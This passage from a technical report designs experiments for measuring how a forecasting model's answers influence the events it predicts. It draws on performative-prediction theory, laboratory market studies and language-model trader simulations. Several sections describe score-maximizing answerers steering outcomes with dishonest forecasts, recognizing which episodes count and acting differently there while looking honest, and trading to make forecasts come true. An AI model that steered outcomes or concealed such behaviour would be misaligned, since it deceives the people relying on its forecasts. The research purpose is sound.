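Drift is a special case, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that people's reactions in general almost always make the best-scoring answer dishonest. If someone picks a smooth reaction curve at random, under mild conditions, the chance that the best-scoring answer is also self-consistent is zero, leaving aside answers of exactly 0% or 100%. In a yes-or-no question, the two can coincide only if leverage is exactly zero at that answer, or if the answer falls exactly where the score gives no advantage to more or less extreme probabilities, which is 50% for the Brier score.

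Oesterheld and colleagues also bounded how far the best-scoring answer can be from the resulting probability and from the self-consistent answer. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the earlier limit implies that the first gap is at most α/2. If α is below 1, the second gap is at most α/(2(1 − α)). At α = 0.1 these limits are 5 and 5.6 percentage points, and at α = 0.3 they are 15 and 21. (The paper's versions, α/√2 and α/((1 − α)√2), are larger by a factor of √2 because they combine the errors on "yes" and "no" into one distance.)

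To see how often errors come close to these limits, the researchers simulated straight-line reactions, which include drift. Up to α = 0.5, the worst cases matched the limits exactly. Above 0.5, the largest gap between the answer and the resulting probability shrank, because the probability follows the answer so closely that almost any answer comes nearly true. For the 60% question, this gap rises to 22 points at α = 0.444, then falls to zero at α = 1, where the answerer has complete control. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the problem had gone away, so it is safer to measure how far the answer has moved from the baseline.

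With more than two possible outcomes, α predicts much less. In the 948 random five-outcome worlds mentioned earlier, the average inaccuracy, measured as combined distance, was 0.10, and half the cases fell between 0.04 and 0.14. The limit based on leverage alone was 0.40 too high on average. A version that also used the best-scoring answer's distance from an even split among the outcomes was only 0.06 too high, but nobody can calculate it until the answer is available. The location of the self-consistent answer affected inaccuracy more than the strength of influence did, though less reliably. Yes-or-no questions with a fixed baseline are therefore the best place to start, because an experimenter who changes α there can predict what a score-maximizer would do.

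A different scoring rule can reduce the distortion. Oesterheld and colleagues found that for yes-or-no questions, rules based on exponential functions can bring the best-scoring answer as close as desired to the resulting probability, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and a model trained this way might never learn to predict well near 50%. They proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this flaw, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can provide the guarantee. Even for yes-or-no questions, if there are several self-consistent answers, the answerer still has a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest.

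### Reporting an interval

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) tries to remove the answerer's choice among self-consistent answers but leave its influence alone. Heitzig doesn't regard the influence as a fault, because people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. The danger is that when several answers would each come true if given, an oracle that can choose among them is also choosing what happens.

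Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, they withhold money and effort, and 10% proves correct. Answers of 80% and 90% would also prove correct. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of picking one. The set must satisfy two conditions. First, if readers narrow it down and act on any part of it, the resulting probability must still be in the set. Second, every probability in the set must result from some such reading. Several sets may qualify, so the oracle reports the smallest, which always exists.

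If the oracle can only report intervals, the calculation is often simple. The oracle starts with a baseline, the probability of success if it says nothing. It works out what the probability would be if it announced that number, then repeats this step with each new result. The interval runs from the baseline to the number where this process settles. Heitzig proved this for reactions that are continuous and never fall as the answer rises, provided that people who hear a range never react more extremely than they would to the individual numbers in it.

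In the startup example, the baseline is 40% and the process settles at 10%, so under these conditions the oracle would report 10% to 40%. Heitzig's worked version violates the last condition because ambiguity unsettles the founder. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set then contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. A variant that must include every self-consistent answer gives 10% to 90%, which treats all three of those answers alike but gives the founder very little information.

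The width of the interval doesn't measure influence under drift, even though the interval shrinks to a single number when the answer has no effect. The baseline is already self-consistent, so the process stops where it starts and the width is zero at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Reversion doesn't meet the conditions, because raising an already high forecast can lower the probability.

Even when the width isn't zero, it measures how far announcements would move the event's probability from its baseline, which depends only partly on leverage. Suppose investors ignore a forecast of 50% and react to other forecasts in proportion to their distance from 50%, so that r = p + α(q − 0.5). With a baseline of 60%, the interval is 2.5 points wide at α = 0.2 and 6.7 points wide at α = 0.4. With a baseline of 80%, it is 7.5 points wide at α = 0.2, which is wider than the interval for the 60% baseline at twice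 the leverage.

When there are several self-consistent answers, a small change in the baseline can change the width suddenly, even though the reaction curve stays the same. If the startup's baseline were 79%, the process would run down to 10%, making the interval 69 points wide. If it were 81%, the process would run up to 90%, and the interval would be only 9 points wide.

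## Simulating people and markets that react to the answer

The third kind of dial replaces the blending formula with simulated or recruited people, whose combined decisions settle the question. This is closer to how forecasts move real share prices, but the answerer's leverage depends on how those people behave.

A simulation of the share-price question might contain 1,000 traders, each with some cash, some shares and a private opinion of what the company is worth. The answerer reports the probability that the price will close above $50. The experimenter shows this number to some of the traders, and every trader decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The price rises if buyers outnumber sellers and falls if sellers outnumber buyers, and random news also moves it slightly. The closing price settles the question. To get the baseline probability, the experimenter runs the same market many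 times without showing anyone the answer.

The traders can be a few lines of code, language models playing characters, or paid volunteers. The experimenter writes the rules for coded traders and can often calculate the leverage in advance. Language models and people are more realistic because they may react in ways nobody planned, but the experimenter then has to measure the leverage.

### What the experimenter can adjust

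The experimenter can change how many traders see the forecast and how strongly each of them responds. If responses are proportional to the forecast, leverage is proportional to the number of traders who see it multiplied by the strength of their response. For example, if leverage would be 0.4 with every trader seeing the forecast, showing it to half of them gives 0.2, and so does showing it to a quarter who respond twice as strongly. As with blending, there are no hidden episodes, because in every episode at least some traders see the forecast.

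The direction of the response is also adjustable. Speculators who expect house prices to rise buy houses, which pushes prices up toward the forecast. Builders who expect the same build more houses, which eventually pushes prices down. A market with both has weaker feedback than one with speculators alone.

The shape of the market's response depends on how much the traders differ. Suppose each trader buys once the forecast reaches a personal trigger. If everyone's trigger is 85%, an answer of 84% brings in no buyers and an answer of 85% brings in all of them. If the triggers are spread evenly between 80% and 90%, each extra point brings in another tenth of the traders. Both crowds have the same total response to a rise from 80% to 90%, but the identical traders all respond at 85%. A score-maximizing answerer's forecasts might then jump too, and an experimenter could mistake the effect of the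 traders' shared trigger for a threshold in the model.

Traders can also trust an answerer more when it has been right recently, and the answerer can forecast further ahead. Economists have tried most of these adjustments on real people.

### Markets in which forecasts set the price

In a *learning-to-forecast experiment*, paid participants predict a price that depends on the average of their predictions. A computer calculates what a trader with each forecast would buy, so participants don't trade and the experiment isolates the effect of expectations. Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, trace the method to work by Marimon and Sunder in 1993.

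A much-copied version comes from Heemeijer and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*. Groups of six people predicted the next price in each of 50 rounds. There were two kinds of market, whose price rules del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, give as

positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

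negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy more, and negative feedback resembles farming, where they plant more and cause a glut. In both markets the self-consistent forecast is 60 and the noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feedback strength is 20/21, or about 0.95, with a positive sign in the first market and a negative sign in the second. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and earnings fell with the squared error until they reached zero at an error of 7.

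Each participant supplies one sixth of the average, so raising one forecast by one unit moves the price by only about 0.16, which is the individual's leverage. The price moves by 0.95 when all six forecasts rise by one unit together.

Heemeijer and colleagues found that prices quickly settled at their equilibrium under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they often stayed away from it and swung widely. If the average forecast is 70, the price under positive feedback is about 69.5, so the group is nearly right and has little reason to change its forecasts. Under negative feedback the price is about 50.5, so the mistake is obvious.

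### What happens as feedback gets stronger

In *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) tested why these markets stay unsettled when similar number-guessing games settle within a few rounds, by changing the features that differed. The market still did not settle when they paid only the most accurate forecaster in each round, or when they also told participants the price formula. It settled when they lowered the feedback strength to 0.67, with all six groups quickly reaching 60.

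Bao and Hommes (2015), in *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, filled part of the gap with a housing market. With speculators alone, the feedback strength was 0.95, and adding builders lowered it to 0.86 or 0.71. They counted a price as settled once it came within 3 of the equilibrium and stayed there. All six markets at 0.71 settled, but took 27 to 42 rounds. None of the five markets at 0.86 or the four at 0.95 settled.

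Hennequin and colleagues ran a more complicated version with 234 participants, who predicted the prices of two goods whose prices depended on forecasts of both. The average price typically differed from equilibrium by 5.4% of the equilibrium price at a feedback strength of 0.7, and by 218.6% at 0.95.

Trend-following explains much of the change. Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 62 and everyone expects the next rise to be 1.3 times as large, so they all forecast 64.6. At a feedback strength of 0.95, the price is 64.4. The forecast was almost right, which encourages everyone to keep extrapolating. At 0.67, the price is 63.1, so the forecast is off by 1.5 instead of 0.2.

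If everyone kept using this rule, swings would grow whenever the feedback strength exceeded 1/1.3, or about 0.77. That threshold lies between the settings where Bao and Hommes saw markets settle and fail to settle. But people extrapolate to different degrees, and they change their methods. In the model that Hennequin and colleagues use, people switch toward whichever forecasting rule has recently worked best. Strong feedback makes trend-following accurate, so more people adopt it, which strengthens the trend.

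Feedback strength alone doesn't determine the result. Hennequin and colleagues also tested a market with a feedback strength of 0.95 in which a higher forecast for one good lowered the price of the other. The two prices often moved in opposite directions, so the trends gave conflicting signals. The average deviation in that market was only 0.138.

A smoother pattern appears in an experiment on how far ahead people forecast. Evans, Hommes and colleagues, in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, had 240 participants predict the price of a chicken that lays eggs, a story that made the underlying finance model harder to recognize. Some participants predicted the next price, while others predicted the average over the next ten rounds. In the underlying model, if everyone looks T rounds ahead, the feedback strength is

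T × d^T × (1 − d) / (1 − d^T),

where d is the weight that traders place on next round's consumption relative to this round's, set at 0.95. The strength is 0.95 for one round, 0.75 for ten and 0.56 for twenty. Mixing the two kinds of forecaster gave two settings in between.

The table combines these results with those of the two experiments that varied strength more directly.

| Feedback strength | Experiment | Markets that converged |
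|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Sonnemans and Tuinstra | 6 of 6 |
| 0.71 | Bao and Hommes | 6 of 6 |
| 0.75 | Evans and colleagues | 13 of 14 |
| 0.82 | Evans and colleagues | 10 of 13 |
| 0.86 | Evans and colleagues | 11 of 18 |
| 0.86 | Bao and Hommes | 0 of 5 |
| 0.95 | Evans and colleagues | 7 of 18 |
| 0.95 | Bao and Hommes | 0 of 4 |

As feedback strengthens, convergence changes in a step in Bao and Hommes's results but gradually in those of Evans and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the definition of convergence. Evans and colleagues required only that a market's estimated final price be closer to equilibrium than its estimated starting price. Under a stricter test, which required the final price to be statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium, the shares of markets that converged were 29%, 23%, 11% and 17% as feedback strengthened, with no clear step. An experimenter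 looking for a threshold in steering should therefore plot a continuous measure as well as a pass-or-fail one.

Looking further ahead also changed how people forecast. More than half of those predicting one round ahead followed trends, while more than a third of those predicting ten rounds ahead adjusted their previous forecast cautiously toward the latest price. Both changes helped steady the market. Varying the forecast horizon is therefore a poor way to isolate the effect of influence, unless the experimenter can hold the forecasting method constant.

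### Why groups of people don't settle the question for one answerer

In the laboratory markets, moderately stronger feedback can move a group from agreeing on the right price to producing large bubbles, even when the pay and the kind of participants stay the same. This supports the idea that influence can have abrupt effects. But the experiments measured whether prices settled, and a bubble is not evidence that anyone was steering prices.

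Most participants had little reason to steer the price, because pushing it up didn't make it easier to predict. A person who expected others to follow a trend could forecast well by following it too, so the bubble came from many people making locally accurate forecasts.

Speculators also had more individual influence in the most stable of Bao and Hommes's markets than in the least stable ones. In the markets without builders, each of six speculators could move the current price by about 0.16 for each one-unit change in their forecast. The markets with builders had only five speculators, so each could move it by 0.19. Each forecast helped set the price one round before the price it was scored on, so it could affect its own score only through the way people reacted to the earlier price.

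An answerer facing unrelated, one-off questions has no price history to extrapolate from. The group results become more relevant if the answerer gets the same question repeatedly, or if many copies of it answer at once. Six copies that raise their forecasts together have the influence of the whole group.

An experimenter can separate the effect of an answerer's own leverage from that of the group's feedback by placing the answerer in a market where each forecast helps set the price that determines its score. The experimenter then varies the weight of the answerer's forecast in the average. At a feedback strength of 0.95, increasing that weight from one sixth to one half raises the answerer's leverage from 0.16 to 0.48 and leaves the group's feedback unchanged. A second comparison weakens the group's feedback by lowering its strength to 0.67, and keeps the answerer's leverage at 0.16 by giving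 it just under a quarter of the weight. If steering changes in the first comparison but not the second, personal leverage is the more likely cause.

Sonnemans and Tuinstra did observe something closer to deliberate interference. When they paid only the most accurate forecaster in each round, 32 of 72 participants entered at least one extreme forecast, often 999 or 1,000. If the other five people forecast 60, a single forecast of 1,000 raises the price to about 209. Participants may have been trying to disrupt the market to improve their chance of winning the next round. This didn't work particularly well, as 12 of the 72 extreme forecasts preceded a win, the one in six expected by chance. When pay depended on each person's own accuracy, at most 11% of participants in any version of the experiment entered such forecasts. Changing the payment rule therefore changed how people used their influence,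 even where the feedback strength stayed at 0.95.

### Trust that follows the track record

Real investors don't give every forecaster equal weight. Kopányi, Rabanal and colleagues (2018), in *Can successful forecasters help stabilize asset prices*, let each participant's influence depend on recent accuracy. They averaged a person's squared errors over the last three rounds, multiplied the average by a sensitivity s, and gave the person a weight proportional to

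exp(−s × average squared error).

They tested sensitivities of 0, 0.1 and 5 on 174 participants in 29 groups of six. At a sensitivity of 0, all members of a group have equal weight. Suppose one person's average squared error is 1 and everyone else's is 2. That person has 18% of the weight at a sensitivity of 0.1 and 97% at 5. With a feedback strength of 0.95, that person's leverage rises from 0.17 to 0.92 between those two sensitivities.

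High sensitivity made swings larger in markets that were already unstable. Moderate sensitivity brought prices closer to equilibrium in stable markets, where it rewarded people who forecast close to the right value. The effect of a typing error depended on the participant's weight. In one group at a sensitivity of 0.1, a participant with a fairly large weight apparently mistyped a forecast as 602.8, and the price jumped. In a group at a sensitivity of 5, a forecast of 583 had no visible effect because the participant had almost no weight in that round.

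This kind of trust makes leverage hard to control. An accurate answerer gains influence, which then makes its next forecast more accurate because the price moves toward that forecast. Early luck could therefore give one copy of a model lasting control while an equally good copy has almost none.

It also changes what the answerer can gain over time. A system trained on its total score over many rounds might benefit from accurate forecasts early on because they give it influence to use later. Fixing the traders' trust before each run is a simpler way to compare chosen levels of leverage. An experimenter who wants to study trust itself can let it vary, but should record the answerer's weight in every round.

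### When the reaction is uncertain

Simulated people may respond strongly to the answer in one run and weakly in the next. This variation gives the answerer a reason to steer even when the answer is a number, a reason it did not have under the simple blending formula. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) explains why, using a decision-maker who reads a forecast and tries to move the outcome toward a target.

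Suppose inflation will be 5% if the central bank does nothing, and its target is 2%. The bank lowers inflation by half the gap between the forecast and the target. A forecast of 4% is self-consistent, since the bank responds to it by lowering inflation by one point, from 5% to 4%. Now suppose the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to lower inflation by the whole gap. A forecast of 4% is still right on average, because inflation will be either 5% or 3%, but its expected squared error is 1.

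A forecast of 3.8% does better. The bank either does nothing, leaving inflation at 5%, or lowers it to 3.2%. The errors are 1.2 points and 0.6 points, and the expected squared error is 0.9. The forecast is 0.3 points below average inflation of 4.1%, but the forecaster accepts this small bias because a lower forecast provokes a smaller and therefore more predictable reaction.

The lottery in the company-profit example lowered the best-scoring prediction for the same reason. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the bias disappears when the forecaster knows exactly how strongly the decision-maker will react. They suggest that uncertainty about the strength of the reaction may help explain long periods of bias in the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. Economists have often attributed this bias to irrationality or to a preference for erring on one side.

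In this example, the bias pulls the forecast toward 2%, the value at which the bank wouldn't react. If simulated traders react only when a forecast differs from the baseline, the honest forecast prompts no reaction, so uncertainty about the traders' strength doesn't bias the answer to a numerical question. If the traders react to something else, such as the gap between the forecast and a target, the experimenter has to include that uncertainty when calculating the benchmark answer.

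### Language models as the people who react

Recruiting hundreds of people to test each level of influence is expensive, so language models are an obvious substitute. Williams and colleagues' work, described earlier, shows that a model can learn to exploit simulated users, but not whether those users react as people would. Their reactions can be compared with the human results from the laboratory markets.

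Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 into Heemeijer's markets. Each copy received nearly the same instructions as the human participants, along with past prices and its earnings, and gave its reasoning before its forecast. The researchers varied how many of its earlier responses each copy could see and how random its output was. With at least three rounds of memory and high randomness, the models reproduced the main difference between the markets. Prices moved quickly to the equilibrium of 60 under negative feedback, overshooting on the way, and more slowly under positive feedback, so the models weren't simply calculating 60 and forecasting it every round.

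However, their forecasting strategies varied less than people's. This is a serious flaw for a dial, because a crowd of near-identical traders can turn a gradual response into a jump. Giving characters different names or ages may not help if they all use the same forecasting rule. It is better to check directly how much their reactions vary, for example by finding the forecast at which each one starts to buy.

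Newer models behave very differently from one another. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 of them in a market with a feedback strength of 0.95, copied from a 2008 experiment in which five of six groups of people produced bubbles. The equilibrium price was again 60, and a bubble meant a price above 300 for at least three rounds. Five models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very close to 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts.

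The experimenter's choice of model can matter as much as the setting of the dial. With the price formula unchanged, replacing one model with another took the price from a steady 60 to peaks above 900. A single model's settings can also matter, as Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run with reasoning switched on and in none with it switched off.

Qwen3-14B came fairly close to the human results overall, but its bubbles had the wrong shape. They peaked after about 7 rounds, compared with 16 for people, and took about 9 rounds to lose half their height, compared with 3. A question about whether the price will be above 300 in round 12 could therefore have a very different baseline and leverage in the two crowds, even though both tend to produce bubbles.

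A more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person. The models that stayed near 60 were among the most advanced, and people rarely behave that way in this market. Some advanced models (o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) also showed signs of recognizing the original experiment when Saxena and colleagues asked them to identify it from the instructions. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which the researchers hadn't given it. New price rules and unfamiliar stories would make recognition less likely.

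Mixing models adds variety but makes the crowd less predictable. Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when used alone. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, some early and others after a long calm period. An answerer predicting prices in such a market faces the kind of uncertain reaction that can reward a biased forecast.

Saxena and colleagues also placed one different model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both started by forecasting 60, then followed the trend. Gemini-3-Flash explained its forecasts by reasoning about what the others would predict, and earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles rose and fell faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market than with six copies of Qwen3-14B, while GPT-5 Mini slowed their rise. This shows that a model can adapt to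 the other forecasters and make the market more volatile in the process. It doesn't show that the model moved the price on purpose, and the researchers did not vary the weight of its forecasts to see whether its behavior changed.

An answerer that can also trade might buy shares to make its own forecast come true. The language models in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) might have reason to do this, because they place orders and also forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead, earning a small bonus for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. To measure the influence of answers alone, the experimenter should let other actors do all the trading.

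Researchers have also compared simulated crowds with real ones outside the laboratory. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated reactions to news and rumors on the Chinese social network Weibo, using records of thousands of real events. One language model summarized what the population had done so far, and another used the summary to write each person's next reaction. The researchers trained both models on real responses. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the real and simulated posts for features such as sentiment and belief, and compared how often each label appeared in the two sets as the discussion developed.

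A prompt-only simulation matched the course of one real rumor at first, then diverged from it. The new method reduced the gap between the simulated and real distributions by 47% compared with methods that lacked the running summary. Characters that sound convincing individually can evidently form an unrealistic crowd, and training on real reactions helps.

A simulation that matches past behavior can still have the wrong leverage. Weibo's records contain people's reactions to what they saw, but leverage depends on what they would have done if the forecast had been different. A more direct test would be to randomly show real people different forecasts for the same question, show the same forecasts to simulated people, and compare the changes in behavior. If ten extra points on the forecast lead another 3% of real people to buy but another 9% of simulated people, the simulation exaggerates the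 response threefold.

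## Measuring what a setting delivers and ruling out side effects

Showing randomly chosen forecasts to real or simulated readers is the most direct way to find out how much influence a dial setting delivers. That influence can differ from the number on the dial. For example, showing a forecast to half the traders delivers less than half the leverage if those traders are the cautious ones. *Measured leverage* is the change in the outcome's probability divided by the change in the answer, when the experimenter assigns answers at random. If an event happens 61% of the time after an assigned answer of 50%, and 69% of the time after an assigned answer of 90%, measured leverage is 8/40, or 0.2.

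Records of the answerer's own forecasts are a poor substitute. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies what researchers can learn from such records. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, the records never show what happens when that question gets a different answer. Nobody can tell how much of the outcome came from the answer and how much from the facts behind it. Adding randomness to the answers solves this problem, and rounding can sometimes help too. An answerer that reports in steps of five points turns estimates of 82.4% and 82.6% into answers of 80% and 85%. The underlying questions are nearly alike, so if the events happen at different rates, the answers are probably the reason. At a leverage of 0.2, though, the rates would differ by only one percentage point.

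Accurate forecasts don't show that influence is absent. In the blended 60% question, the event happens 60% of the time after an honest answer of 60%, at every blending weight. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react to them. Such predictions can still be useless. At a blending weight of 1, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is right about the odds every time but gets the worst possible expected Brier penalty, 0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of situation to an echo chamber, because the forecaster never sees data that conflict with its predictions.

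"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) defines a measure of influence called ε-sensitivity. A system is ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by some distance never shifts the distribution of outcomes by more than ε times that distance. For a single yes-or-no question, we can treat the answer as the only parameter. The shift is then the change in the event's probability, so the smallest valid ε is the largest leverage between any two answers.

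Measured leverage therefore gives a lower bound on ε, but not an upper bound. The earlier bank-run example has three self-consistent answers because the reaction is steeper in the middle, where leverage reaches about 1.25. Comparing assigned answers of 5% and 95% would give a leverage of 0.94, which is below 1 and would seem to guarantee only one self-consistent answer.

### When two dials are interchangeable

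An experimenter can combine the first two dials by blending the answer into the outcome with weight α in a fraction f of episodes and ignoring the answer in the rest. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same expected score as a weight of fα in every episode, provided the answerer can't tell the episodes apart.

To prove this, suppose an answer q earns a score of S₁ if the event happens and S₀ if it doesn't. If the event has probability r, the expected score is

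S₀ + r(S₁ − S₀).

In the episodes where the answer counts, r is αq + (1 − α)p. In the others, r is p. An answerer that can't tell them apart gives the same q in both, so S₁ and S₀ are also the same. Its average expected score is

S₀ + [f(αq + (1 − α)p) + (1 − f)p](S₁ − S₀).

The part in square brackets simplifies to fαq + (1 − fα)p, which is the drift formula with weight fα. This holds for every scoring rule that depends only on the answer and one yes-or-no outcome. It fails for the two-draw score described earlier and for the company-profit forecasts, because the squared gap between q and r isn't linear in r.

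The answerer must not be able to tell the episodes apart. The table shows four ways to get an average weight of 0.1 with a baseline of 60%. In all four, an answerer that can't tell which episodes count should answer 61.25%, which lowers its Brier score by about 0.0001 per episode compared with answering honestly.

| Episode share f | Weight α when the answer counts | Best answer when it counts, if the answerer can tell | Best answer elsewhere | Average penalty saved, if the answerer can tell |
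|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 61.25% | none | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 80% | 60% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% or 100% | 60% | 0.024 |

An answerer that can recognize the important episodes gives extreme answers in those and honest ones in the rest. In the last row, this saves it almost 200 times as much as it could save without knowing which episodes are important. Its average answer could still look honest. If it chose 0% and 100% equally often when its answer counted, the average over all episodes would be 59%.

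The table also suggests a test for leaks. The experimenter trains several copies of a model on each combination and compares their answers. Since the four designs produce the same outcomes for any given answer, copies that can't tell the episodes apart should behave alike. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something is letting them tell the episodes apart.

### Testing for influence

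When people or simulated traders produce the outcome, the experimenter has to check whether the answer affects it. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test modeled on randomized medical trials. For each case, a coin flip chooses a prediction of 0 ("it won't happen") or 1 ("it will"), regardless of the facts. The coin flip is necessary because a good forecaster's predictions would match many outcomes even if nobody read them. The experimenter records each prediction and its outcome in a two-by-two table. A chi-squared test then gives the probability that outcomes would differ at least this much between the two predictions if the predictions had no effect. A probability of 5% or less counts as detecting influence.

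Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive a formula for the number of cases needed. Suppose the event happens in a share a₀ of cases after a prediction of 0 and a share a₁ after a prediction of 1. They fill in the table with the counts these rates would produce on average, calculate the chi-squared statistic, and find the group size at which it reaches the 5% significance line of 3.841. The number of cases per group is

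N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²].

Distinguishing an outcome rate of 50% from one of 60% takes about 190 cases per group, while distinguishing 50% from 52% takes about 4,800. The second difference is a fifth as large, so the test requires about 25 times as many cases.

These numbers are too low for planning an experiment. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe them as the minimum for reliable detection, but with this many cases the *expected* difference only just reaches the significance threshold. The observed difference will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time, so the experiment will miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time requires roughly twice as many cases, or about 390 and 9,800 per group.

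For any fixed budget, some amounts of influence are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 cases per group and outcome rates near 50%, the smallest detectable difference under the formula is about 4.4 percentage points, and requiring 80% power raises it to about 6.3. A setting with less influence than this will often look the same as one with none, so the experimenter should report how much influence the test could have missed.

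Detecting a weak effect on a rare outcome reliably can take more than 100,000 records. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset recording how outcomes respond to different deployed models, and Gower-Winter and Krempl had to adapt one. They used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click, which was rare, as the outcome. In the full data for men, position had a statistically significant but tiny effect. The test found it in only 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. Because a position on a page isn't a forecast, these results tell us little about how people respond to forecasts.

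The test also compares averages across all cases, so opposite effects can cancel out. If forecasts raise the chance of half the events by ten points and lower that of the other half by ten points, the two groups being compared will have the same average outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their method can't rule out influence when this happens. An experimenter should test each type of question separately, especially those where people might react in opposite ways.

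Simulations allow a version of this test that needs far fewer runs. The experimenter can run the same market twice with the same traders and the same random news, changing only the assigned answer. Suppose a higher answer can only push the closing price up, and raises the chance of a close above $50 from 50% to 52%. Then in about 2% of pairs, only the run with the higher answer will close above $50. Six such pairs are enough for statistical significance, and 300 pairs will produce six on average. Without pairing, the same comparison needs 4,800 runs in each group.

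Another quick indicator is the share of people who changed their behavior. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) call this the performative response rate in *Performative Learning Theory*. In their example, a company counts the drivers who changed their route because of a navigation app's predictions. If no traders change their orders after seeing a forecast, the setting has no leverage. But a high response rate doesn't prove that it has leverage, because speculators and builders might all react and leave the price where it was.

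Assigned answers also have to affect readers in the same way as the answerer's real ones. Randomly assigned forecasts are usually inaccurate, so traders who adjust their trust to the track record would soon stop trusting them, and measured leverage would be too low. Fixing the traders' trust in advance avoids this. Resetting the simulation after each question keeps one assigned answer from affecting how traders respond to the next. The experimenter must also wait long enough for people to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of new route recommendations, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new lending model.

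### Why two answers are not enough

Gower-Winter and Krempl's test assigns only two predictions, 0 and 1. That suits a system that only answers yes or no, but an answerer that reports probabilities might influence outcomes with predictions between 0 and 1.

The clearest example is Chan's reversion formula, in which confident forecasts push an event's probability back toward 50%. With a baseline of 90%, the probabilities are as follows.

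| Assigned answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting probability | 50% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Answers of 0% and 100% both lead to a probability of 50%, so a test that used only these would find no influence, however many cases it included. A test that used only 25% and 75% would also miss the effect. Comparing 50% with 100% would reveal a difference of 40 percentage points.

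Adding a third level at 50% is enough to reveal this curve, but real readers' reactions may bend somewhere else. About five levels are a safer start, with extra ones near any point where readers might suddenly react, such as a threshold at which many of them would buy. The levels should also cover the model's likely answers. A model that answers between 55% and 80% responds to the leverage in that range, which may be very different from the average between 0% and 100%.

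Closely spaced answers provide more local detail but need far more data. With a baseline of 60% and a blending weight of 0.1, assigned answers of 0% and 100% produce outcome rates of 54% and 64%. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about 190 cases per group for this comparison. Answers of 50% and 70% produce rates of 59% and 61%, and comparing them takes about 4,600 cases per group. It makes sense to start with widely spaced answers, including 50%, and add closer ones where the curve seems to bend.

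With the whole curve, the experimenter can calculate the expected score for every possible answer and find the benchmark answer for that setting. This works for simulated markets that don't follow a simple formula.

### Side effects of turning the dial

Answers might differ between two settings for reasons other than the incentive to steer, because the setting also affects other things. In a housing market, replacing speculators with builders weakens the feedback from forecasts to prices, but it also changes how prices behave when nobody publishes a forecast. The experimenter therefore has to estimate this baseline again at every setting.

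Even in a blended experiment, where the baseline stays fixed, the task changes. The table shows three effects for a baseline of 60%.

| Blending weight α | Lowest attainable Brier penalty | Extra penalty for missing the best answer by 10 points | Episodes needed to learn the baseline, relative to α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.239 | 0.006 | 1.6 |
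| 0.3 | 0.238 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.232 | 0.002 | 2.8 |

A better average score at a higher setting therefore doesn't mean the answerer has become a better forecaster. At a weight of 0.4, the penalty for a mistake is only a fifth of what it is without influence, so training does less to correct mistakes and the answers may become more erratic. The baseline is also harder to learn, because it makes up a smaller part of each outcome's probability.

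Rodemann and colleagues found a similar trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They proved upper limits on the error of a model trained on one group of people and then used on a wider population. In German records of job seekers, the limit rose as predictions sent more people to training courses. A higher limit means that data from one setting provide weaker guarantees about another, though the actual error isn't necessarily larger.

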